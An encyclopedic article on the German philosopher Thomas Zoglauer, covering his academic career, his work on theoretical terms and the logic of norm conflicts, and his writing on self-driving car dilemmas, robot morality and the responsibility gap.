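# Thomas Zoglauer: career and work in logic, ethics and the philosophy of technology

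## Education, posts and role at Cottbus

Thomas Zoglauer (born 1960) is a German philosopher and adjunct professor at the Brandenburg University of Technology Cottbus-Senftenberg (BTU). He has written on logic, the philosophy of science, applied ethics and the philosophy of technology. Readers interested in the ethics of machines are most likely to find him through a 2016 essay on robotics, neural prostheses and responsibility, or through *Ethische Konflikte zwischen Leben und Tod* ("Ethical conflicts between life and death", 2017), which devotes one of its ten chapters to robot ethics and self-driving cars. Both appeared about 25 years after he completed a doctorate on a subject unrelated to robots.

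### Studies and qualifications

Zoglauer comes from Remseck-Neckarrems, near Stuttgart, and studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at the University of Stuttgart. His doctoral dissertation dealt with theoretical terms, which are scientific words such as "force" whose meaning or measurement depends on the theory that uses them. His publisher's author page, frommann-holzboog's *Thomas Zoglauer*, says he finished it in 1991, but the University of Stuttgart, which awarded the degree, gives 1990 in the lecturer's biography for its 2026 doctoral course, *Philosophy of Science*. Both may be right, because German doctoral candidates normally have to publish the thesis after passing the oral examination, which can easily take a year.

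Zoglauer held a teaching post at Cottbus, in Brandenburg, from 1993. He completed his habilitation there in 1997, the German qualification after the doctorate that entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently at a university and usually requires a second major thesis. His thesis was on norm conflicts, situations in which two valid duties cannot both be fulfilled. In 1998 frommann-holzboog published it as a 352-page book, and Zoglauer became a lecturer in philosophy at the BTU.

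The habilitation has no close equivalent in Britain or the United States, but the career of Karsten Weber, a philosopher with whom Zoglauer later wrote a book, illustrates how it works. According to his curriculum vitae, published by OTH Regensburg, a technical university in Bavaria, Weber finished the procedure on 15 December 2003 and received the degree "Dr. phil. habil." Four months later he gave an inaugural lecture and received the licence to teach philosophy and the title of Privatdozent, which denotes a licensed university teacher without a professorship. Neither step brings a salaried job. Zoglauer has the same degree, and his 1998 lectureship looks like the counterpart of Weber's second step, although frommann-holzboog uses only the general word "lecturer".

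### A professor without a chair

Zoglauer has been an *außerplanmäßiger Professor* since 2006, according to his biographical record, *Zoglauer, Thomas 1960-*, in KrimDok, a criminology catalogue run from the University of Tübingen. The title literally means "professor outside the plan", that is, outside the university's list of budgeted professorships, and is usually translated as "adjunct professor". A university confers it on a habilitated lecturer with a proven record in research and teaching, usually after several years. Zoglauer received it nine years after his habilitation. He may call himself professor and is expected to continue teaching, but he does not hold a chair, which would bring a salary, staff and a say in running the department.

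An adjunct professor is also different from an honorary professor, the title Weber has held at the BTU since the winter of 2007. German universities give the honorary title to people whose main work is elsewhere, and Weber was then a professor at Opole in Poland.

An adjunct professor can also hold a paid post, and Zoglauer took one up at the BTU in 1993. frommann-holzboog describes him as "since 1993 Studienrat" there. Studienrat is the grade at which a tenured teacher normally starts at a *Gymnasium*, the academic type of German secondary school. Universities also employ some teachers at this grade, mainly to teach.

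The Tübingen catalogue KrimDok lists Zoglauer as a philosopher and grammar-school teacher, and adds that he taught mathematics, physics and philosophy, the three subjects he had studied, at grammar schools. It does not name the schools or give dates. Tübingen's theology catalogue, IxTheo, lists the same two occupations in *Zoglauer, Thomas 1960-*, but this is not independent confirmation, since both catalogues display the same record, with the same number. The only source cited in that record is the German Wikipedia article on him.

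The two accounts need not conflict. He may have taught in schools before 1993, alongside his university work, or after it. The publisher's note does not help with the last possibility, because it was probably written between 1998, its latest date, and 2006, the year of the professorship it leaves out. It is reasonably certain that he held a schoolteacher's grade, and that he held it at the university from 1993, but it is unclear when he taught in schools.

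### Teaching at Stuttgart and Freiburg

Zoglauer has kept up, or resumed, a connection with the university where he studied. An undated author note on a bookshop's site, Lesehits' *Peter Klimczak*, describes him as adjunct professor at the BTU and lecturer at the universities of Freiburg and Stuttgart. This note is the only evidence for the Freiburg post. His Stuttgart teaching is much better documented because the university's Graduate Academy, which trains doctoral researchers in general academic skills, publishes its programme online. The academy scheduled him for five courses between June 2025 and June 2026, all in English and each held on two days, one or two weeks apart.

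In the first, the University of Stuttgart's *Ethics of Science* (June 2025), participants were to discuss cases of fraud and misconduct, the freedom of research and the ethics of publication, and to learn how researchers win funding and publish in high-ranking journals. Stuttgart's *Critical Thinking for Scientists* (October 2025) covered errors in reasoning, especially about probabilities. Its topics included Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds inside every group reverses when a researcher pools the groups, and the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in a way that no consistent set of probabilities can justify. Stuttgart's *Argument structures in scientific research papers* followed in February 2026.

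The remaining course ran twice, in July 2025 as the University of Stuttgart's *Philosophy of Science* and again in June 2026. Of the five courses, it is the closest to his doctorate. The syllabus covers how scientists form concepts, how far theories shape what observers think they see, and the dispute between Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper held that science advances by trying to refute its theories, while Kuhn held that scientists mostly work inside a shared framework until it breaks down. The syllabus also includes social constructionism, the view that scientific facts are in some sense a product of society, which Zoglauer has also discussed in his writing on truth. The listed topics of the courses on ethics, critical thinking and the philosophy of science do not include robots or artificial intelligence, but these courses serve doctoral researchers from any field, so they are a poor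 guide to his own current work.

So he was still teaching at Stuttgart in 2026. The latest dated evidence for Cottbus is the author note to Zoglauer's *Constructed Truths*, published in February 2023, which lists him at both the BTU and Stuttgart's Graduate Academy.

### Philosophy at a technical university

The BTU opened in 1991, soon after German reunification and two years before Zoglauer arrived. For a time it had a faculty of philosophy and social sciences. An online display of documents from the university's history, BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Showcase*, includes diagrams from a 2011 text by H. Thomas on the founding and abolition of the faculty, under the title "Eine verlorene Innovation" ("A lost innovation"). In 2013 the state of Brandenburg merged the university with the Lausitz University of Applied Sciences, which had a campus in the town of Senftenberg, and the merged institution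 took the present double name. Older notes therefore place Zoglauer at "BTU Cottbus" and newer ones at "BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg", although he did not change employer.

At the BTU, Zoglauer's work belonged mainly to the chair of philosophy of technology. The university's publication repository, hosted by KOBV, the library network of Berlin and Brandenburg, lists 14 items by him, all in German and published between 2009 and 2017, and assigns 12 of them to this chair. Eleven of the 14 date from 2012 or later, so at least nine of the publications assigned to the chair appeared in the years after the text on the faculty's abolition. This suggests that the philosophy of technology continued at the university after the faculty was abolished. The assignments show how the university classifies his publications, but they do not establish what post he held there.

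Of the 14 items in the repository, seven are book chapters, two are whole books, two are book reviews, two are journal articles and one is a conference paper. The earliest is "Die Technisierung des Gehirns" ("The technicisation of the brain"), from 2009. Two pieces on freedom and autonomy followed in 2010, one on the ontology of artefacts (what kind of thing a made object is) in 2012, and an entry on norm conflicts in 2013. The two reviews, from 2013 and 2014, concern a book on morality in extreme situations and a book on moral dilemmas. The essay on robotics and responsibility came in 2016.

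A few of the publications belong to other parts of the university, two to applied media studies and one to communications engineering. Two of the 14 items are shared with Peter Klimczak, who teaches media, cultural and technical sciences at the BTU and works on artificial languages, social media and artificial intelligence. Lesehits lists both men with *Truth and Fake in the Post-Factual Digital Age*, a volume on disinformation and the technology that might limit it. Zoglauer had studied physics long before he came to Cottbus. The setting there may have encouraged his turn towards machines, since a philosopher in a large humanities faculty would have had less reason to publish with engineers, but this is a guess from the list of co-authors.

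### Books

The table has the books for which a date is available.

| Year | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | *Normenkonflikte* | Conflicts between duties |
| 2007 | *Tödliche Konflikte* | Moral decisions about life and death |
| 2015 | *Verbesserte Menschen* (with Karsten Weber) | Human enhancement |
| 2016 | *Einführung in die formale Logik für Philosophen* | Formal logic |
| 2017 | *Ethische Konflikte zwischen Leben und Tod* | Moral dilemmas, including self-driving cars |
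| 2023 | *Constructed Truths* | Truth and fake news |

The logic textbook very likely first appeared well before 2016, the year given in the BTU repository, because Bookbot's *Thomas Zoglauer*, a bookseller's list of his works, includes a fifth edition. *Constructed Truths* also exists in German, as *Konstruierte Wahrheiten*.

IxTheo lists two further titles without a year. *Konstruiertes Leben* ("Constructed life") is about the ethics of human genetic engineering. *Technikphilosophie* ("Philosophy of technology") is filed among his works without distinguishing between author and editor. His role is also unclear in two 1994 volumes that frommann-holzboog lists as works "by or with" him. *"Natur" im Umbruch* is about the concept of nature in philosophy, science and the theory of art. *Technomorphe Organismuskonzepte* is about models that biologists and engineers borrow from one another. If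 he had a substantial part in this second volume, his interest in the border between living things and machines goes back to his first years at Cottbus. Nothing on Bookbot's list is newer than *Constructed Truths*.

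## Scientific terms, logic and conflicts between duties

### Measuring a force

Zoglauer's doctoral thesis criticized the structuralist school in the philosophy of science. Its title, in frommann-holzboog's translation, is "The Problem of Theoretical Terms - a Critique of the Structuralist Theory of Science". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in Physics* (2002) uses the name "structuralism" for three related research programmes that Joseph Sneed, Günther Ludwig and Erhard Scheibe started from the early 1970s onwards. They are unrelated to the French structuralist movement in linguistics and anthropology. Zoglauer dealt mainly with Sneed's programme, which Wolfgang Stegmüller developed in Germany.

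Structuralists think of a theory mainly as a family of mathematical structures, its models, rather than as a list of statements. On this view, someone who applies Newtonian mechanics to the solar system claims that the solar system is one of those models. This becomes a problem when the claim contains quantities that Sneed called theoretical for the theory, meaning that every way of measuring them presupposes that the theory already holds of some system. Position is not theoretical for Newtonian mechanics, because it can be measured with a ruler, but force is. A physicist can calculate force from mass and acceleration, which assumes Newton's second law, or read it off a spring balance, whose scale was marked on the Newtonian assumption that the forces on a weight at rest cancel out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science*, Newton's laws, together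 with special laws such as gravitation, also determine what "force" means.

This creates a circle. To check whether the theory holds for a weight bobbing on a spring, the physicist needs to know the force on the weight. But any measurement of that force presupposes that the theory holds for some other system, such as a spring balance. Checking whether it holds for the balance requires another measurement of force, so the checks either go on forever or lead back to the weight.

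Sneed's solution was the Ramsey sentence, devised by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, which replaces a theoretical term with "there is something that ...". The physicist no longer claims that the force has a certain value, only that there are some mass *m* and some force *f* for which *f* = *ma* fits the observed motion. Testing this claim requires only positions and times. But as it stands the claim is empty, because any motion satisfies it if one sets *m* = 1 and lets *f* equal the acceleration.

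Newton's second law becomes testable when it is combined with special laws and with constraints that link different experiments. Suppose the force also obeys the spring law, *f* = −*kx*, where *x* is the displacement and *k* the stiffness of the spring. Then the acceleration must stay proportional to the displacement, which an experimenter can check with a camera. Suppose also that the spring keeps its stiffness and that the masses of two weights add up when they are tied together. The square of the period of oscillation is proportional to the mass, so if two weights have periods of 3 and 4 seconds on the same light spring, the pair must have a period of 5 seconds, because 9 + 16 = 25. An experimenter can test this prediction without measuring a force.

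The thesis has four chapters. The second reconstructs Newtonian mechanics in the structuralist manner and criticises Sneed's criterion and the structuralist model of theories in separate sections. The third deals with measurement and its dependence on theory, and the fourth with holism, the view of Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine that experiments test whole bodies of assumptions and never a single statement. This outline shows what Zoglauer criticised but not why. One weakness of the criterion is that it covers *every* way of measuring a quantity, including ways that nobody has invented yet, so a survey of existing instruments cannot show that a term meets it. It is unclear whether Zoglauer made this objection. Structuralists themselves later worked out a more formal test.

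The debate continued after his thesis. In *New account of empirical claims in structuralism*, Andreas (2010) sought a better way to state what a structuralist theory claims about the world, and returned to Rudolf Carnap's idea that theoretical terms are interpreted only indirectly.

### A logic textbook

By the time of his habilitation, Zoglauer had also written a textbook, *Einführung in die formale Logik für Philosophen* ("Introduction to formal logic for philosophers", 1997). It was a 171-page paperback and has since reached a sixth, revised edition.

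The book is for philosophy students, including those who work alone. It assumes no mathematics and has solutions to the exercises at the back. The 2002 edition starts with analytic philosophy, then covers propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and" and "if", and predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some" (Zoglauer, 2002). It also teaches natural deduction, a way of writing proofs in which each small step follows a stated rule. Other topics are modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Short introductions often leave out deontic logic. Zoglauer may have included it because he was finishing a thesis on conflicting duties, but this is an inference from the dates.

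### How two duties produce a contradiction

According to the publisher's summary, Zoglauer sets out the logical structure of norm conflicts in his habilitation thesis, *Normenkonflikte* ("Norm conflicts"), compares procedures for solving them, and asks how far traditional ethical theories help. The case studies include organ transplants, civil disobedience, the trials over the Berlin Wall shootings, and conflicts of values in technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects.

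Another of the cases is Kant's prohibition on lying. In Kant's famous example, a murderer at the door asks where a friend is hiding. Let A stand for answering truthfully and B for protecting the friend, and suppose that silence would give the friend away. Write O(A) for "A is obligatory". The standard derivation in deontic logic then runs as follows:

1. O(A): there is a duty to answer truthfully.
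2. O(B): there is a duty to protect the friend.
3. A and B are not possible together.
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B): two duties combine into one.
5. So O(A and B), from 1, 2 and 4.
6. Whatever is obligatory is possible: "ought implies can".
7. So A and B are possible together, from 5 and 6. This contradicts 3.

Lines 5 and 7 follow from the others, so anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to give up one of the remaining five.

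| Premise given up | Solution | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, one of the duties | One duty outweighs the other, or has an exception | Someone must rank the duties or justify the exception |
| 3, the impossibility | Find a third course of action | Often there is none |
| 4, the combination rule | Each duty binds on its own, but there is no duty to do both | People combine duties all the time |
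| 6, "ought implies can" | A person can be guilty of something unavoidable | Morality demands the impossible |

Kant himself rejected the second premise, since he held that real duties cannot conflict and that truthfulness allows no exception. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early 20th century, held that most duties are only prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. In *Rezension* ("Review"), Zoglauer (2013) explains that on Ross's model the weaker duty remains valid but gives way to the stronger one. Weighing does not help when the duties are equally strong. Zoglauer's example is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother in a concentration camp has to give up one of her children. Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, saw this as a symmetrical conflict with no rational ground for either choice.

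Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, gave up the combination rule. Under the harsher "dirty hands" model, anyone in a norm conflict has to break a norm and becomes guilty by doing so. Zoglauer applies this model to the plank of Carneades, an ancient puzzle in which two shipwrecked men fight over a piece of wood that can carry only one. Pushing the other man off is wrong under the model, although non-moral reasons can justify it, and whoever does it is left feeling guilty. Since both duties stay in force, a defender of this model has to give up either the combination rule or "ought implies can".

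### Exceptions that are themselves rules

The 2013 review of Guntolf Herzberg's *Moral extremer Lagen* ("The morality of extreme situations") also gives a good idea of Zoglauer's own preference. Herzberg drew many of his cases from concentration camps and the Gulag, and argued that people in mortal danger cannot be held to the normal rules. He proposed a "fuzzy ethics" in which the same act can be both right and wrong, and in which people in an overcrowded lifeboat may even kill an innocent person if they have agreed to draw lots.

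Zoglauer calls Herzberg's approach innovative and promising but raises several objections. He argues that rules guide people, especially when they have to decide quickly and cannot consider every feature of the case, and that each exception weakens respect for the rules. Herzberg also uses "moral" in two senses, one for normal life and one for emergencies, so Zoglauer thinks he should mark each use with an index. The notation above would then have two different O's, which would remove the contradiction but leave Herzberg with two moralities.

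Zoglauer's main worry is where the exceptions would stop. People also face mortal danger outside lifeboats, and if it can justify killing an innocent person, he asks, why can it not justify torturing a terrorist who knows where a bomb is hidden? He says he is not arguing for torture. He also does not think that requiring general agreement would help, because many citizens, particularly in the United States, regard torture as a legitimate way to prevent attacks.

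Zoglauer proposes limiting the exceptions and turning them into rules that state when someone may break a norm and what they may then do. In the derivation, he gives up one of the first two premises by changing "never do A" to "never do A, except in circumstances C". This makes a separate morality for emergencies unnecessary, but it also makes the proposal depend on how one determines C.

### The hijacked airliner

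Nearly all of *Ethische Konflikte zwischen Leben und Tod* (2017) is about possible exceptions to the prohibition on killing or torture. Zoglauer begins with torture to save lives, then discusses the killing of innocent people, cases involving aeroplanes and trams, shipwrecks, the end of life, embryos, robots, war and terrorism. Only the tenth and last chapter is about method.

The second chapter discusses the 2005 German Aviation Security Act. Merkel's *§ 14 Abs. 3 Luftsicherheitsgesetz* (2007) takes its title from Section 14(3), which allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it against human lives and there was no other way to stop it. The obvious model for this scenario was the attacks of 11 September 2001. Adamski's *Luftsicherheit und Terrorismus* (2006) mentions nuclear power stations, tower blocks and packed stadiums during the football World Cup,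 which Germany was about to host.

The Federal Constitutional Court struck the clause down on 15 February 2006 for two reasons. First, the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in such a case. Second, the Court held that a state which kills innocent people on board to save others treats them as mere objects, and so violates their right to life and their human dignity, even if they probably have only minutes to live. The Court saw no such violation of dignity if only the attackers were on board.

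This is a norm conflict of the form above, between a duty to protect the people on the ground and a duty not to kill the passengers. The Court resolved it by limiting the duty to protect to means that the constitution permits. Not everyone accepted this ruling. Beestermöller (2008), in *Darf der Staat doch Unschuldige opfern?*, examined the argument that a state which may send conscripts to their deaths may also shoot down an airliner. He pointed out that a state may conscript only its own citizens, so the analogy could not cover foreign passengers.

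The book's third chapter compares the airliner case with the trolley problem, devised by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Zoglauer had already discussed the tram cases over more than twenty pages in *Tödliche Konflikte* (2007). He states his own view of them in *Rezension* (2017), a review of Marcel Baumann's book on terrorism. He writes that if a tram's brakes fail on a slope and it is heading for five people, every reasonable person will divert it onto a side track, even though one person is standing there, but that nobody will push a fat man off a bridge to stop it. In the first case the death is a side effect, while in the second it is the means of saving the five.

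The review does not apply this distinction to the airliner, and it is not obvious which of these cases the airliner resembles. A common test is whether the plan would still work if the victim were absent. Shooting down an airliner with only hijackers on board would stop the attack just as well, so the passengers' deaths look like a side effect, as on the side track. But Zoglauer uses a different test in a footnote on Paul Maxwell, a 15-year-old boat boy who died when the IRA blew up Lord Mountbatten's boat in 1979. He compares Maxwell to the fat man, arguing that the bombers could reach their goal only in this way. By that standard the passengers are also a means, since the air force cannot destroy the aircraft without killing them. The footnote is hard to reconcile with the main text, where he writes that the IRA could have avoided the boy's death by shooting Mountbatten instead.

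Thomson's argument about duties also makes shooting down the airliner harder to justify than diverting the tram. According to Hochschule Osnabrück's *Ethik autonomes Fahren II* (2019), she holds that the conflict on the tracks is between a duty not to kill five people and a duty not to kill one, and that the duty to the five is stricter. That fits a driver, who will kill someone either way. But if the air force does nothing, the hijackers do the killing. Its duty to the people on the ground is therefore a duty to rescue them, and most philosophers who distinguish such duties from the duty not to kill consider them weaker.

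### Reflective equilibrium

The last chapter of the 2017 book opens with reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit together. Zoglauer traces it to a 1951 article by the American philosopher John Rawls. He says in a footnote that he had applied it to norm conflicts in *Normenkonflikte* and *Tödliche Konflikte*, so he has used it since at least 1998.

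The tram cases illustrate the process. The principle "save as many people as possible" fits the judgement that one should divert the tram but conflicts with the judgement that one should not push the fat man. Either the principle or the second judgement has to change, and most people would rather change the principle to "save as many people as possible, but do not use anyone's death as a means". The new version also explains why a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others. The process then starts again with the airliner case.

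Zoglauer titles one part of the chapter "From local to global reflective equilibrium". Philosophers usually distinguish a narrow equilibrium, between principles and judgements, from a wide one that also includes background theories and facts, and his move from local to global is probably similar. The step matters because his book covers a wide range of cases. A rule about side effects that settles the tram cases will also have consequences for painkillers that shorten a patient's life and for civilians who die in an air raid. This resembles the holism in his doctoral thesis, according to which experiments test many assumptions together, although he doesn't draw the connection in any of his reviews of ethics books.

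In the 2013 review he insists that rules and intuitions should carry equal weight. In his view, applying a rule strictly, without regard for the particular case, is as bad as relying on intuition alone.

In *Der richtige Weg ist kein Spaziergang* ("The right way is no stroll"), Beisbart defends reflective equilibrium but reports critics' objection that intuition is an unsuitable starting point, because people who begin with prejudices may end with a coherent system of prejudices. Slave owners, for example, could make their principles fit their judgements.

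In his reviews, Zoglauer comes closest to a reply when he requires a judgement to generalise beyond the single case. This stops people from making exceptions for themselves or their friends, but it is not enough, because "members of that group may not own land" is already general. He does better on a related point, that agreement does not make a norm right. In *Rezension*, a review of Wulf Kellerwessel's book on the American philosopher Michael Walzer, Zoglauer (2006) endorses Kellerwessel's criticism that shared values cannot replace a justification for universal norms. In the Baumann review he adds that a murderer's belief in his own justification does not make the murder justified. Both points apply to slave owners who all agree with one another. But then coherence among shared intuitions cannot be sufficient either, and something else has to rule out the bad starting points.

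A minimal morality might do this. It is the subject of the chapter's final part, which follows a part on moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a society or framework. In Walzer's version, which Zoglauer describes in the 2006 review, basic principles of justice and elementary human rights hold for everyone, and each culture fills in the rest in its own way. Such a core would give the equilibrium some fixed points. But Walzer supports it by pointing to what moralities have in common, and Zoglauer rejects this kind of appeal to agreement. He calls this gap in the justification the main weakness of Walzer's ethics. He was also doubtful about Kellerwessel's alternative, the discourse ethics of Karl-Otto Apel, which derives norms from what people must accept in order to argue with one another. He objected that it works only with people who are willing to argue, which fanatics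 are not.

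## Robots, self-driving cars and responsibility

### From organisms to cyborgs

Zoglauer and Wolfgang Maier edited *Technomorphe Organismuskonzepte* (1994), a volume of 16 papers on models shared by biology and engineering, more than twenty years before Zoglauer published on robots. Zoglauer wrote the opening chapter, on the transfer of models as a means of interdisciplinary research. Some chapters follow ideas from engineering into biology, such as Renato Mazzolini's on mechanical models of the body in the 16th and 17th centuries. Werner Nachtigall's chapter deals partly with the reverse, bionics, which is the attempt to model machines on living things.

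A well-known difficulty with this kind of borrowing is that a biologist who describes the heart as a pump has to explain where its purpose comes from, since no engineer gave it one. A similar question arises about made things, the subject of Zoglauer's 2012 paper "Zur Ontologie der Artefakte" ("On the ontology of artefacts"). Is a hammer a hammer because of its shape, its maker's intention or the way people use it? The answer matters more for a robot that learns, because such a robot may do something that neither its maker nor its user intended.

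Genetic engineering also blurs this border, because it lets people design part of a living thing. Zoglauer discussed its use on humans in *Konstruiertes Leben* (2002).

His papers from 2009 and 2010 are about the brain and free will. KOBV lists "Die Technisierung des Gehirns" for 2009 and "Sind Freiheit und moralische Autonomie eine Illusion?" ("Are freedom and moral autonomy an illusion?") for 2010. The other 2010 paper, on freedom between self-determination and determination by others, is the first chapter of *Grenzen der Autonomie*, edited by List and Stelzer. He was probably interested in the subject earlier, because frommann-holzboog already names the philosophy of mind among his research areas, and IxTheo lists an undated title by him on rationality and free will.

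People often deny that a robot can be responsible because its program and surroundings determine what it does. But some neuroscientists hold that the brain determines what a person does in much the same way. If they are right, and this rules out responsibility, then people aren't responsible either. Compatibilists avoid that conclusion by arguing that people act freely when they act for their own reasons, even if those reasons have causes. By that argument, a machine with its own reasons could also be responsible, at least in principle.

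In his part of *Verbesserte Menschen* ("Improved people"; Weber and Zoglauer, 2015), Zoglauer set out the main ethical arguments about enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to improve healthy people. He assessed it critically in terms of freedom, social justice, equality of opportunity and well-being. These standards can conflict. For example, banning a memory drug would restrict adults' freedom, but if most students took the drug, the rest would feel forced to take it too. And if it raised everyone's marks equally, nobody would have a better chance of a good job.

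Weber wrote about the cyborg, which is part human and part machine, and how science fiction shaped the idea before it influenced medicine and neurotechnology. A year later, Zoglauer mentioned cyborgs in the title of his own work, "Wie Robotik, Neuroprothetik und Cyborg-Technologien unser Verständnis von Handlung und Verantwortung verändern" ("How robotics, neuroprosthetics and cyborg technologies change our understanding of action and responsibility"). The joint book may have led him to the subject.

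The title does not specify what changes, but an example shows why the question arises. Suppose a paralysed woman controls a robotic arm through electrodes in her brain. She wants to pick up a cup, but the software decodes the signal incorrectly and the arm knocks boiling water over a nurse. The movement began in her brain, but she did not intend it. It resembles a muscle spasm, for which nobody would blame her, except that she chose to use the arm and knew that it makes mistakes. An autonomous robot selects and carries out actions without a human directing each step, so there may be no person who intended the particular movement.

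Zoglauer is not known to have explained why he took up these subjects. The author notes from frommann-holzboog and Lesehits list his fields but not his reasons. The dates and titles of his works fit a path from biological models through genes, brains and enhancement to robots. They would also fit a series of invitations from editors, since half of his items in the BTU repository are book chapters.

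### Crash dilemmas and German law

The robot chapter of Zoglauer's 2017 book has six parts of only a few pages each. It begins with moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. After a part headed "Die Roboter kommen!" ("The robots are coming!"), it covers whether robots can act morally, robot laws, drones and "killer robots", and the responsibility gap. His conclusions are not clear from the headings.

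Lawyers considered such crashes long before self-driving cars existed. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, goes back to the jurist Josef Kohler, who in 1915 imagined a driver who cannot stop but can still steer, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for killing A when B or C would have died if the car had gone straight on. Kohler's driver reacts in a fraction of a second, whereas the programmer of a self-driving car decides in advance and, as Kirchmair puts it, "in cold blood".

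Kirchmair also points out that the car usually has to choose between probabilities. Suppose it estimates that braking in its lane has a 30% chance of killing two cyclists, while swerving has a 50% chance of killing one pedestrian. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 if it brakes and 0.5 if it swerves. A rule that minimises expected deaths would make it swerve, although the pedestrian was in no danger until the car turned towards her.

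An ethics commission appointed in 2016 reported to the German government on automated driving in June 2017. The typeset pages of Zoglauer's book date from early August that year, so he probably wrote his chapter without having seen the report. The commission rejected distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age or sex. It also rejected offsetting victims against one another, but thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

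The Autonomous Driving Act, which took effect in July 2021, turned part of this into law. Section 1e(2) of the amended Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

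So the car must damage a parked van rather than run over a child, but it may not use the child's age as a reason to spare her instead of the man beside her. The clause does not settle whether the car should kill one person to save three, because group size is not a personal characteristic.

Kirchmair criticises the act for not regulating dilemmas comprehensively. He argues that the state's duty to protect life, under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, gives minimising harm a prominent role, potentially even if this means weighing lives against each other. He also thinks the law has to settle such dilemmas, because otherwise manufacturers will. In 2016 a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians.

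Kirchmair considers programming a self-driving car fundamentally different from the hijacked airliner case, where the German constitutional ruling seems to weigh against counting lives. One difference is that the air force knows which passengers it will kill, while a programmer writes a rule for strangers, any of whom it might later save. This makes the rule easier to accept in advance, but it does not help the pedestrian in the example above, who may never use such a car and still bears the risk.

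### Whether a robot can act morally

The answer depends on how much one demands of a moral agent. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), demand little. According to Loh, in *Roboterethik*, they propose to ascribe moral capacity to every being that faces situations that require a moral decision. On this view, a self-driving car in a crash dilemma has moral capacity.

A stricter view separates behaving in line with a norm, acting for a reason and being answerable. Adults usually do all three at once, but a machine may not. Suppose a self-driving car's software follows the norm "keep the number of deaths as low as possible", and the car swerves to avoid two children in the road and kills a bystander on the pavement.

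The car acted in line with that norm. An investigator can establish this by comparing the swerve with the alternatives, without knowing the software. But a car that skidded on ice in the same direction would have conformed just as well, and nobody would call the skid moral conduct.

It is harder to determine whether the car acted for a reason. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, not because it is his duty. The car was at least sensitive to the right facts, since it would have stayed in its lane if there had been one child in the road and two people on the pavement. Some philosophers would accept this as a kind of acting for a reason. Others also require an agent to understand why deaths matter, or to be able to reject the norm, and a program that only minimises a number meets neither requirement.

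A self-driving car is not answerable for a death it causes. Its sensor log may explain why it swerved, but nobody can reasonably resent or punish the car. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that there is no point in holding something responsible if the reactions of others cannot affect it, mentally or physically. Today's machines cannot be affected in either way.

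Lauwaert and Oimann think machines may one day be able to feel pain. They imagine a scientist who gradually replaces a person's neurons, over a month, with microchips that do exactly the same work. If the person can still feel pain afterwards, being made of silicon does not rule out pain. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude only that one should not dismiss the possibility. Feeling pain would not be enough for responsibility anyway, since a dog can feel pain and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase.

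The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a negative sense, functioning without human intervention, from a positive one, weighing considerations and deciding accordingly. A car can be autonomous in the negative sense but not in the positive sense, which is the one that matters for responsibility. Kirchmair notes that SAE International, the engineers' association that defines the levels of driving automation, now discourages using the word.

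### Robot laws and armed robots

The next part of Zoglauer's chapter is headed "Robotergesetze" ("Robot laws"), which probably refers to the three laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with this first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

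The ranking resolves conflicts between different laws, because the lower law always gives way. It cannot resolve the car's conflict, which arises within the first law because the car injures the bystander if it swerves and the children if it does not. The car needs another rule to choose, such as one that counts victims or distinguishes harming from failing to rescue, and that rule then determines the choice instead of the laws.

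Asimov's first law would forbid armed robots, but armies already use armed drones. Most have a human operator who decides when to fire. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that one type, the Kargu-2, may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without a data connection to an operator.

Lauwaert and Oimann use the example of a drone to show how responsibility might shrink. A soldier who kills a terror suspect with a working pistol is wholly or largely responsible for the death. In a second case, the soldier gives a drone a description of the suspect, the drone searches the area and reports a match, and he orders it to fire. Because of a manufacturing defect, the drone has identified the wrong man. Most people would probably consider this soldier less responsible, since he relied on the drone for his information. If a person's responsibility falls when a machine takes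 over part of the decision, perhaps the person has none when the machine makes the whole decision.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Zoglauer gives the argument its own part at the end of his chapter, but whether he accepts it is unknown. In outline, it runs as follows:

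1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over the events that caused it.
2. Once an autonomous learning system is running, nobody has control over its decisions.
3. So no person is morally responsible for the harm these decisions cause.
4. The system itself cannot be morally responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

The conclusion is stronger than the common complaint that it is hard to find the culprit, because in a true responsibility gap nobody would be to blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, the crew had left the doors open and the designers had also made mistakes. Lauwaert and Oimann call this a problem of many hands, since several people were responsible and the difficulty was to work out how much blame each deserved.

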